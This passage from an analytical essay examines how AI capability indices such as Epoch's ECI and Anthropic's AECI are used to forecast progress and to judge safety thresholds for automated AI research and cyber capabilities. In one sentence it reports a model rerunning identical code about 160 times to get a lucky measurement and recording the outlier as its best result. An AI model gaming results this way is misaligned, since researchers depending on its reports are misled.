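| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
| 13 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 164.5 | 161.2 to 169.9 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168.0 | 164.5 to 174.1 |

A single release is weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the line, a level the trend would not have reached until April 2027, but it was still just inside the interval. Three months earlier, the best model in Epoch's data had been 2 points below the line, so someone looking for a change of pace in August might have suspected a slowdown.

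The comparison also assumes that the values come from the same scale. Epoch's trend uses the method that preceded the Bayesian version of November 2026. Both versions use the same two anchor models, but this guarantees agreement only at 130 and 150, so the newer method could stretch or compress the scale above 150. It would have to stretch that part of the scale by a third to account for the whole gap between 168 and 174, which seems unlikely. A stretch of 10% would account for 2 of the 6 points.

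Older revisions show how much values can move between the anchors. The next table converts the capabilities in the 2025 paper to ECI points and compares them with the September 2026 values.

| Model | 2025 paper | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
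| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

Part of the change occurred because the 2025 paper lists Claude Opus 4 with a limited amount of thinking, while the index later switched to each model's best result across settings, as Aigazine reported. Changes of about 2 points are small compared with progress over several years, but they equal almost two months of the trend. A forecaster should therefore compare a new model with a trend fitted to values from the same version of the index.

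METR's central estimate was that capabilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

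The public ECI gives a rough comparison. The record score rose by 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and then by 18 points a year, or 1.2 times as fast, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Using Fable 5.2 as the endpoint raises the ratio to about 1.4, which is within METR's interval but well short of a doubling. These ratios depend heavily on which models are at the ends of each period.

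### Converting an index into working time

An ECI of 170 doesn't tell most people what a model can do. A 50% time horizon is easier to interpret. The formula by Ho and colleagues from the previous section gives it in minutes:

$$\text{time horizon}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives 181 minutes. Every additional 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon. If capability rises by $b$ units a year, the doubling time in months is

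$$12\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{3.69\,b}$$

For $b=0.55$, this is 4.1 months. The paper gives about five months in its text and about four in a footnote. The footnote is correct, but five months corresponds to the slowest pace in the confidence interval, 0.45 units a year.

The paper extends the trend to October 2028 and forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Small differences in the forecast capability have a large effect on this result:

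| Basis for October 2028 | Capability | Hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend that includes data from before 2023 | 3.80 | 210 | 1.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5 plus three years at 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| GPT-5 plus three years at 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| Forecast in the paper's main text | 4.40 | 1,920 | 11.4 | 48 |
| Forecast in its appendix | 4.50 | 2,780 | 16.6 | 70 |
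| GPT-5 plus three years at 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The paper's interval matches the rows for 0.45 and 0.67 if a week has 168 hours. The corresponding central forecast would be about 8 weeks, and getting the paper's 17 requires using the appendix's capability of 4.5. The unit is also misleading, because time horizons measure working time and nobody works 168 hours a week. The paper's 17 weeks would be about 70 ordinary working weeks, or well over a year of one person's work.

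In the first row, including data from before 2023 lowers the forecast from 70 working weeks to 5. The two forecasts differ by only 0.7 units on the capability scale, but the conversion to working weeks is exponential, so the results differ by a factor of 13. The published interval doesn't account for this choice of data or for uncertainty about the conversion formula.

### Testing the conversion

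Ho and colleagues got the R squared of 0.85 by fitting the formula to a random 60% of the models with time horizons and using it to predict the other 40%. Because the split was random, most of the models in the test probably had capabilities similar to those of some models in the fit. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula would work for models far stronger than any in the data.

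Two later models are a harder test of the formula. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI of 150.0 and Opus 4.6 an ECI of 155.0. The formula converts these scores to time horizons of 180 and 392 minutes, while METR measured 293 and 719. The predictions were too low by factors of 1.6 and 1.8, equivalent to about three to four ECI points. These errors are modest for a quantity that doubles every few months. The formula was more accurate about the growth between the two models, predicting a factor of 2.2 compared with the measured 2.5.

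For models with an ECI above 165, the conversion extrapolates beyond the data behind it. An ECI of 165 converts to a time horizon of about 30 hours, which is how long the longest of METR's tasks take people. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 converts to 124 hours, or about three working weeks, which is longer than any task in METR's original set.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's own estimates also depend on a modelling assumption. If $p$ is the probability that model $j$ completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, METR's original method fits

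$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

The 50% time horizon is then $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. The formula implies that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a given model by the same amount.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible rising curve, shared by all models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes can therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

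To check for overfitting, the researchers divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and predicted results on families left out of the fit. Their two new models had better average scores than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the difference could have been chance. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave almost the same results. The flat region therefore affects the history of the trend more than the horizons of recent AI models. When horizons rise rapidly through that region, ability improves less than the increase in minutes suggests.

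Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R squared of 0.996, and better than the horizons from the researchers' own improved model did. METR's plot may therefore be closer to a plot of ability than to one of human time. The ECI's correlation with time horizons could likewise show mainly that two estimates of ability agree, which is reassuring for the index but doesn't establish that a given ability corresponds to a certain number of hours.

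The quality of the human times adds further uncertainty. METR usually combines the times of the people who succeeded at a task, but for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's value. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue for tasks longer than those in METR's set.

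### Horizons at 80% success

Someone who wants to delegate work may need a model to succeed more than half the time. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor that depends on $\beta$:

$$t_{80}=t_{50}\cdot 2^{-\ln(4)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6, a 50% horizon of 100 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 20 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the 80% horizon is only 9 hours. Errors in the curve's slope therefore affect 80% horizons, in addition to any error in the conversion from the ECI.

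A November 2026 comparison by Naam suggests that the combined error can be very large. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derived from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the 2025 formula had the same slope at 80% success, these factors would correspond to 23 and 24 ECI points, or more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch's rate.

Such a gap could arise even if the ECI ranks models well, because a company's own work may be harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. For example, the instructions may be less complete or success may be harder to judge. The derived horizons also extrapolate the relationship between ability and time, which could also contribute to the gap. Whatever the cause, an ECI-based horizon is a poor guide to how long a company can leave a model to work alone. A company can measure that better by testing models on samples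 of its own tasks.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update presents evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. It includes diagnostics for the time horizon and a measure called the MCI, which has its own modelling method.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest why a separate measure of ability can be useful alongside the time horizon. An ability estimate needs only the pattern of successes and failures, so it doesn't depend on an assumption about how difficulty grows with the time people take. This matters most for long tasks, because timing people on them is expensive. However, like the ECI, the estimate has no familiar unit.

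According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

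### Sources of forecast error

Forecasts from an index can fail even if its underlying trend continues, because the measurement changes too.

**A changing mix of benchmarks.** Each new benchmark changes what the index measures. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, benchmarks became harder at a steady pace and models were tested on a random selection of them, but people design real benchmarks with current models in mind. If recent benchmarks suit reasoning models, as Lewis suspects, part of the measured acceleration is an artefact. Time horizons could have the same problem if METR's tasks favour the same skills, so their agreement with the ECI on an acceleration in 2024 is only partly independent evidence.

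**Revised past values.** A new result can change the estimates for old models, as the comparison of ECI values from 2025 and 2026 showed. METR (2026) also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, when it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Most new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but in a trend that mixes the two versions, a change in the tasks could still look like a change in the pace of progress. A fair test of a past forecast uses the values that were available when the forecast was made, because later revisions may contain information the forecaster didn't have.

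**Few informative benchmarks at the frontier.** The best models have the fewest benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide, or more than five months of progress, for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's interval is wider partly because the model is further from the anchor models. Time horizons have gaps for a different reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure some releases late or skip them.

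**Tasks that a program can check.** Benchmark builders prefer tasks that software can grade, and developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that the three metrics with clear acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Progress may be slower in work where success is hard to verify, so a correct forecast of the index can still lead to a wrong forecast of AI's effect on that work. METR's tests of judgment are early evidence for this concern, but they include too few tasks to show how large the difference is.

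### When an index forecasts better than one benchmark

The main advantage of an index is that it covers a wider range of capability levels than a single benchmark. In the example from the previous section, the expected score on WeirdML rises from 59% at an ECI of 150 to 76% at 160. A straight line through these scores predicts 93% at 170 and an impossible 110% at 180, while the ECI's curve predicts 88% and 94%. An S-shaped curve fitted to WeirdML alone could also avoid impossible scores, but the benchmark would still saturate.

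An index also averages out some of the peculiarities of single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared how well different scores predict METR's time horizons:

| Predictor | R squared |
|---|---|
| Capability estimate from all benchmarks | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveBench | below 0 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |

FrontierMath did better than the combined estimate, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. In all, six single benchmarks beat the combined estimate, but each was compared on at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined estimate. With so few models, a high value can easily be luck. Combining benchmarks has a further advantage, because another 20 had too few models in common with METR's data to be compared individually.

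These numbers support using an index to predict broad measures of ability, especially when single benchmarks are noisy, saturated or missing for many models. They don't show that the index is the best predictor of scores on any particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better if that benchmark depends on abilities the general index doesn't capture.

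WeirdML V2 is a possible example. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fit the WeirdML V2 index, with no sign of the acceleration seen in the ECI. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Applying the ECI's faster trend to WeirdML V2 would probably have overestimated progress. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

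## Using an index for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has committed to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. An error at a threshold can lead to a dangerous model being released or a harmless one being withheld, whereas forecasters can correct a wrong estimate when better data arrive. The best-documented example of an index used to assess thresholds is the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

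Anthropic uses the AECI to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI accelerates the development of better AI.

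Anthropic used to test whether a model had reached the capability threshold by giving it a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them clearly fell short. By April 2026 its models passed almost all of the tasks, so the results could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic began using the trend in the AECI for part of this assessment instead.

### The AECI and its slope ratio

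Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, explains the method. Anthropic fits Epoch's curve to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few models and benchmarks appear in both Anthropic's data and Epoch's, so only a small number of scores link the two datasets. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values. Most of the benchmarks are also below Mythos Preview's level, which makes its AECI value less certain.

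To see whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic fits the two-piece line described in the previous section. It takes each model's best setting and keeps only the models that set a company record. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The lowest and highest ratios were:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
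|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The doubling in the policy corresponds to a ratio of 2, and the result can fall above or below that depending on the breakpoint. The higher ratio is also very sensitive to error, because Mythos Preview is the only model after the breakpoint used for it and came out only two months later. Each point of error in Mythos Preview's AECI therefore changes the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4.

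Anthropic checked the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when benchmarks or models are left out, but also writes that the size of the bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method. Both can be true if the line always bends upwards but by very different amounts.

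Anthropic says the largest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic kept the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. Developers probably track the skills they are trying to improve, so an index of tracked benchmarks may rise faster than an index chosen by someone else.

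### Why Anthropic found the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic uses the index to rule out the possibility that AI is accelerating AI development. If general capability isn't improving faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up development. If it is improving faster, the cause could be AI, more staff, more computing power or a good idea. The AECI did start rising faster with Mythos Preview, so it couldn't rule out acceleration by AI, and Anthropic needed other evidence.

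It gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, with little help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show only in its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a doubling.
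- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information than it published. The second reason is sound, but it makes the index less useful as a warning, since a model that dramatically accelerates research would affect the slope only after its successors appeared.

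The productivity argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose that a productivity multiplier $u$ speeds up progress by a factor of $u^{\varepsilon}$. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported, or about 40. That implies

$$40^{\varepsilon}=2,\qquad \varepsilon\approx 0.19,\qquad 4^{\varepsilon}\approx 1.3$$

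With an exponent of 0.5, the reported fourfold gain would already double the pace. The verdict can therefore depend on the exponent, which is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. The fourfold gain is also a rough input, since it comes from staff members' impressions of their own productivity.

Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold mainly because, in everyday use, it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also published examples of the model's poor judgement. In one, after finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement,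 and recorded an outlier as its new best result. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The AECI in later system cards

If Mythos Preview had marked the start of faster progress, later models should have continued on the steeper line. The next release was Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic conceded the model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through earlier models, while Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, which is within the margin of error. In May, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

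In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size and suspects that more time passed between its training and its evaluation than for other models. On that reading, the April jump came from moving to a larger class of model, and a similar jump could happen again only if Anthropic moved to a still larger class.

Two more Mythos models followed. Each has a counterpart called Fable, which is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave only trusted partners access to Mythos 5.

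| Model | Date of system card | AECI (95% interval) | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | | 1 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | | on it |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | above |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | above |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | above |

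The values for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Opus 5 had the highest AECI so far, but Anthropic couldn't statistically distinguish its score from Mythos 5's and left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio. Including it would probably have lowered the ratio, because the top score had risen less than a point in about six weeks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 interprets the jump as a one-time event that moved the trend line up without making it steeper. The later models fit this interpretation. On the September version of the index, Mythos 5 has an AECI of 159.5, so Mythos 5.1 gained 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or about 11 points a year. That is far below either of the steeper slopes in the April table. However, the two models' intervals overlap almost entirely, so the comparison is weak evidence against a modest acceleration.

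A single jump can still matter for a threshold. Anthropic put the old pace at 13.6 points a year in its calculations for Opus 4.7, so a 5.8-point jump equals about five months of progress at that pace. A model could reach a dangerous level about five months earlier, even if progress never sped up again.

For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured acceleration with the AECI and a set of internal indicators that it largely keeps private. To judge whether a model could replace researchers, it continued to rely on everyday use. It didn't run its old research tasks on Mythos 5.1, but it reported results from a newer test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

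METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and found it particularly good at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear numerical measure of success, but below expert level in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR considered the strong training result consistent with an above-trend increase in specific skills relevant to AI research. The AECI, which showed no new break, averages such skills with many others.

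Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate from the previous section of an acceleration of about 1.9 times and possibly up to 3. He also argues more generally that Anthropic gathers data and then decides by overall impression, though he considers most of the resulting decisions good.

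METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the dispute. If the true value is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and 3 is near the upper end of the plausible range, there is a roughly 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled. Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI caused the acceleration. But Mowshowitz's complaint about the method seems fair, because Anthropic hasn't published an AECI value or slope ratio that would change its verdict.

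### Equal averages and a cyber trigger

The AECI is at least aimed at a broad question, the overall pace of progress. A general index is a poorer fit for a danger that comes from one skill. Suppose a developer averages four rescaled scores with equal weight and has decided to restrict any model that scores 75 or more in cybersecurity:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Cybersecurity | Average |
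|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 75 | 45 | 70 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 85 | 70 |
| Model C | 78 | 78 | 74 | 62 | 73 |

A and B have the same average, but only B is above the cyber trigger. If the developer used the average alone and restricted models scoring 72 or higher, it would restrict C and release B. Lowering the limit to 70 would restrict B, but also A.

A different kind of average doesn't help. The geometric mean penalises low scores, but the concern here is a high score, and the geometric means of A and B are 68 and 70, both below C's. Taking each model's highest score would put B first with 85, but it would treat A's 80 in coding as almost as alarming as B's 85 in cybersecurity, so the developer needs the cybersecurity score itself.

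Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had practically the same AECI in July, but Opus 5, which Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks, was substantially worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. In biology, Anthropic gave both models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are only anecdotal evidence, but they influenced Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology despite similar test scores.

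Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction. It was prompted by evidence about a specific skill, rather than by the AECI or the threshold for automated research.

### Epoch's Cyber ECI

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates every model's capability using only its scores in that domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). A mathematics ECI of 160 therefore means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

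The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become far better at hacking and its ECI would rise only as much as its other skills improved. For the Cyber ECI, Epoch first adds 34 cyber benchmarks and refits all the benchmarks together. Some models, such as an early version of Mythos Preview, have enough cyber results for a Cyber ECI but too few other results for a general one.

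*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses this index to examine Anthropic's claims. The released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were probably above trend, and Mythos Preview was probably further ahead, but the intervals overlap.

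These leads assume that the trend would have continued in a straight line on Epoch's scale. "7 months ahead" refers to a point on the trend line that no model had yet reached, unlike a lag, which is measured between two existing models.

Many observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some had seen results for the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared the models on benchmarks that were nearly saturated. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The gap became visible when newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. A cyber trigger therefore can't reliably distinguish between models that solve nearly all of its hardest tests.

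The ceiling assumed for each benchmark also matters. Epoch set ExploitGym's ceiling at 65% because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its software flaws allow a full attack. Epoch reports that its results hardly change with any ceiling of 50% or more.

The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. Some measure the share of single attempts that succeed, while one of OpenAI's counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on each task would score 20% on the first kind and about 93% on the second. The fit can account for much of this difference because it estimates a separate difficulty for every benchmark, as long as testers use the same number of attempts for every model.

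Epoch's June analysis mentions only about 15 benchmarks, while the documentation has 34. These numbers could both be right if Epoch counts parts of a suite separately, including each of OpenAI's 15 simulated networks. OpenAI's test suite would then supply almost half of the entries and weigh heavily in the estimates for OpenAI's models.

Even a cyber index hides differences between skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write a program that exploits it. Epoch's benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage to look for vulnerabilities, so higher spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited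 program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws and perhaps a smaller one in finding them.

The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them affects safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic lets all users search source code for flaws, which helps defenders, but still blocks more dangerous uses. A single Cyber ECI trigger couldn't separate models that are good at finding flaws from models that are good at exploiting them.

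### Why domain indices can't compare long-run pace

Epoch AI warns against plotting the cyber, mathematics and software indices together to see which rises fastest, because its method makes all of them rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI.

The reason lies in the slopes. Suppose ability in some domain is $M$, and that across models it has risen $\rho$ times as fast as general capability $C$, so that $M=M_0+\rho\,C$. If the log-odds of a score on a benchmark in that domain are $k(M-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the domain's own scale, then

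$$k(M-\delta)=k\rho\left(C-\frac{\delta-M_0}{\rho}\right)$$

This is the ECI's usual curve with a slope of $k\rho$, so the domain's faster progress appears in the fit as a steeper benchmark. When Epoch estimates capability from scores, it divides by that slope, which removes the difference in pace.

For example, suppose log-odds rise by 2 a year on mathematics benchmarks and by 1 a year on coding benchmarks, while the general index rises by 10 points a year. The fit then gives the mathematics benchmarks a slope of 0.2 and the coding benchmarks a slope of 0.1. Dividing each yearly log-odds gain by its slope yields 10 points a year in both domains.

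A sudden departure from the usual relationship is still visible. If a model's mathematics performance is 1 higher on the log-odds scale than its general capability predicts, its mathematics ECI is 5 points above its general ECI. The same difference in coding would produce a gap of 10 points, because coding benchmarks have a gentler slope. A 5-point lead therefore represents different amounts of extra skill in different domains, so developers should set a separate trigger level for each.

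One could compare the pace of progress in two domains by measuring a quantity that has its own unit, such as the length of task a model can complete in each.

### Error at the threshold

The AECI interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a width of 10.8 points. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, that equals nine and a half months of progress. The interval for Opus 5 in July was 9.3 points wide, or about eight months of progress. If Anthropic had set a threshold inside either interval, it couldn't have said with confidence whether that model had passed it.

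Even these intervals may be too narrow. To obtain them, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the range that covers 95% of the results. Any two such samples share most of their benchmarks, which keeps the results close together. For a simple average of $n$ independent scores with variance $s^2$, the variance between samples is

$$\frac{s^2}{0.8\,n}\,(1-0.8)=0.25\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

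The standard deviation is therefore half the usual standard error. This should also be roughly true of an IRT fit, although it isn't a simple average. If the intervals are meant to account for all the other benchmarks Anthropic might have chosen, they should perhaps be about twice as wide.

Refitting the index can also move a model across a threshold. Between July and September, the AECI of Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5 and that of Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.7, although neither model had changed. Both would have been above a threshold of 161 in July and below it in September. Anthropic notes that such shifts are well within the error bars. A company that tied consequences to a score would still need to freeze one version of the index for this purpose, or compare new models with a specific older model instead of a fixed value.

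How close to the trigger a developer should act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a false alarm cost $F$ and a miss cost $L$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model is really above the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and waiting one of $pL$, so acting is better when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+L}$$

The next table assumes that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about what the AECI intervals imply, and that all nearby capability levels are equally likely before measurement.

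| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Points below the threshold | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 99 times | 1% | 5.8 | 5.1 |

If the true standard deviation is twice as large, the last two columns double. In the last row, a developer that worries mainly about misses would then act ten months early and impose many unnecessary restrictions. More precise measurement would reduce both kinds of error, but it requires benchmarks near the model's level, which are scarce.

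### Domain triggers, profiles and screening

The most direct alternative is a separate trigger for each danger. Anthropic's policy already has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones, which the company assesses using tests and experts from those fields. Separate triggers can detect when a model is unusually strong in one skill, but they also produce more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off each of ten independent triggers, it has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Each trigger also relies on fewer tests than a general index. Epoch requires only two benchmarks for a domain-specific ECI, so one faulty test can badly distort the score.

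A profile reports several scores without combining them. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels that compare AI with human abilities. Such a profile would show the difference between models A and B if it had a scale for the relevant skill. The OECD has no separate scale for cybersecurity or biology because it designed the indicators to help policymakers understand AI's general abilities. Five broad levels also make it hard to see a model approaching a threshold, although they avoid a false impression of precision.

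The third use of an index is to decide when to test further. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publicly discuss how the new model changes the risks. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Anthropic could require a new round of testing whenever the AECI score rises by a set number of points.

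This use suits a general index best, because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing and the index can be set to respond early. But a specialised model, like Model B in the cyber example, would not stand out on a general index, so a developer would also need to run a few inexpensive tests for each danger on every model, whatever its overall score. METR's findings for Mythos 5.1 suggest the same for AI research, where some relevant skills may have improved faster than before while the AECI showed no further acceleration.

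### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII.

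These criteria include the model's size, training data and computing power, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. One criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. Annex XIII doesn't name any benchmark, set a passing score or explain how to combine results.

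Neither the Act nor the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models contains a composite score. The Act does allow the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators as technology develops, so the Commission could introduce one. Computing power has an advantage as a threshold because a provider can estimate it before training begins and it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. But it is a poor measure of what a model can do. An index would measure capability more closely, but the legal limit could move whenever someone added a benchmark or refitted the scale.
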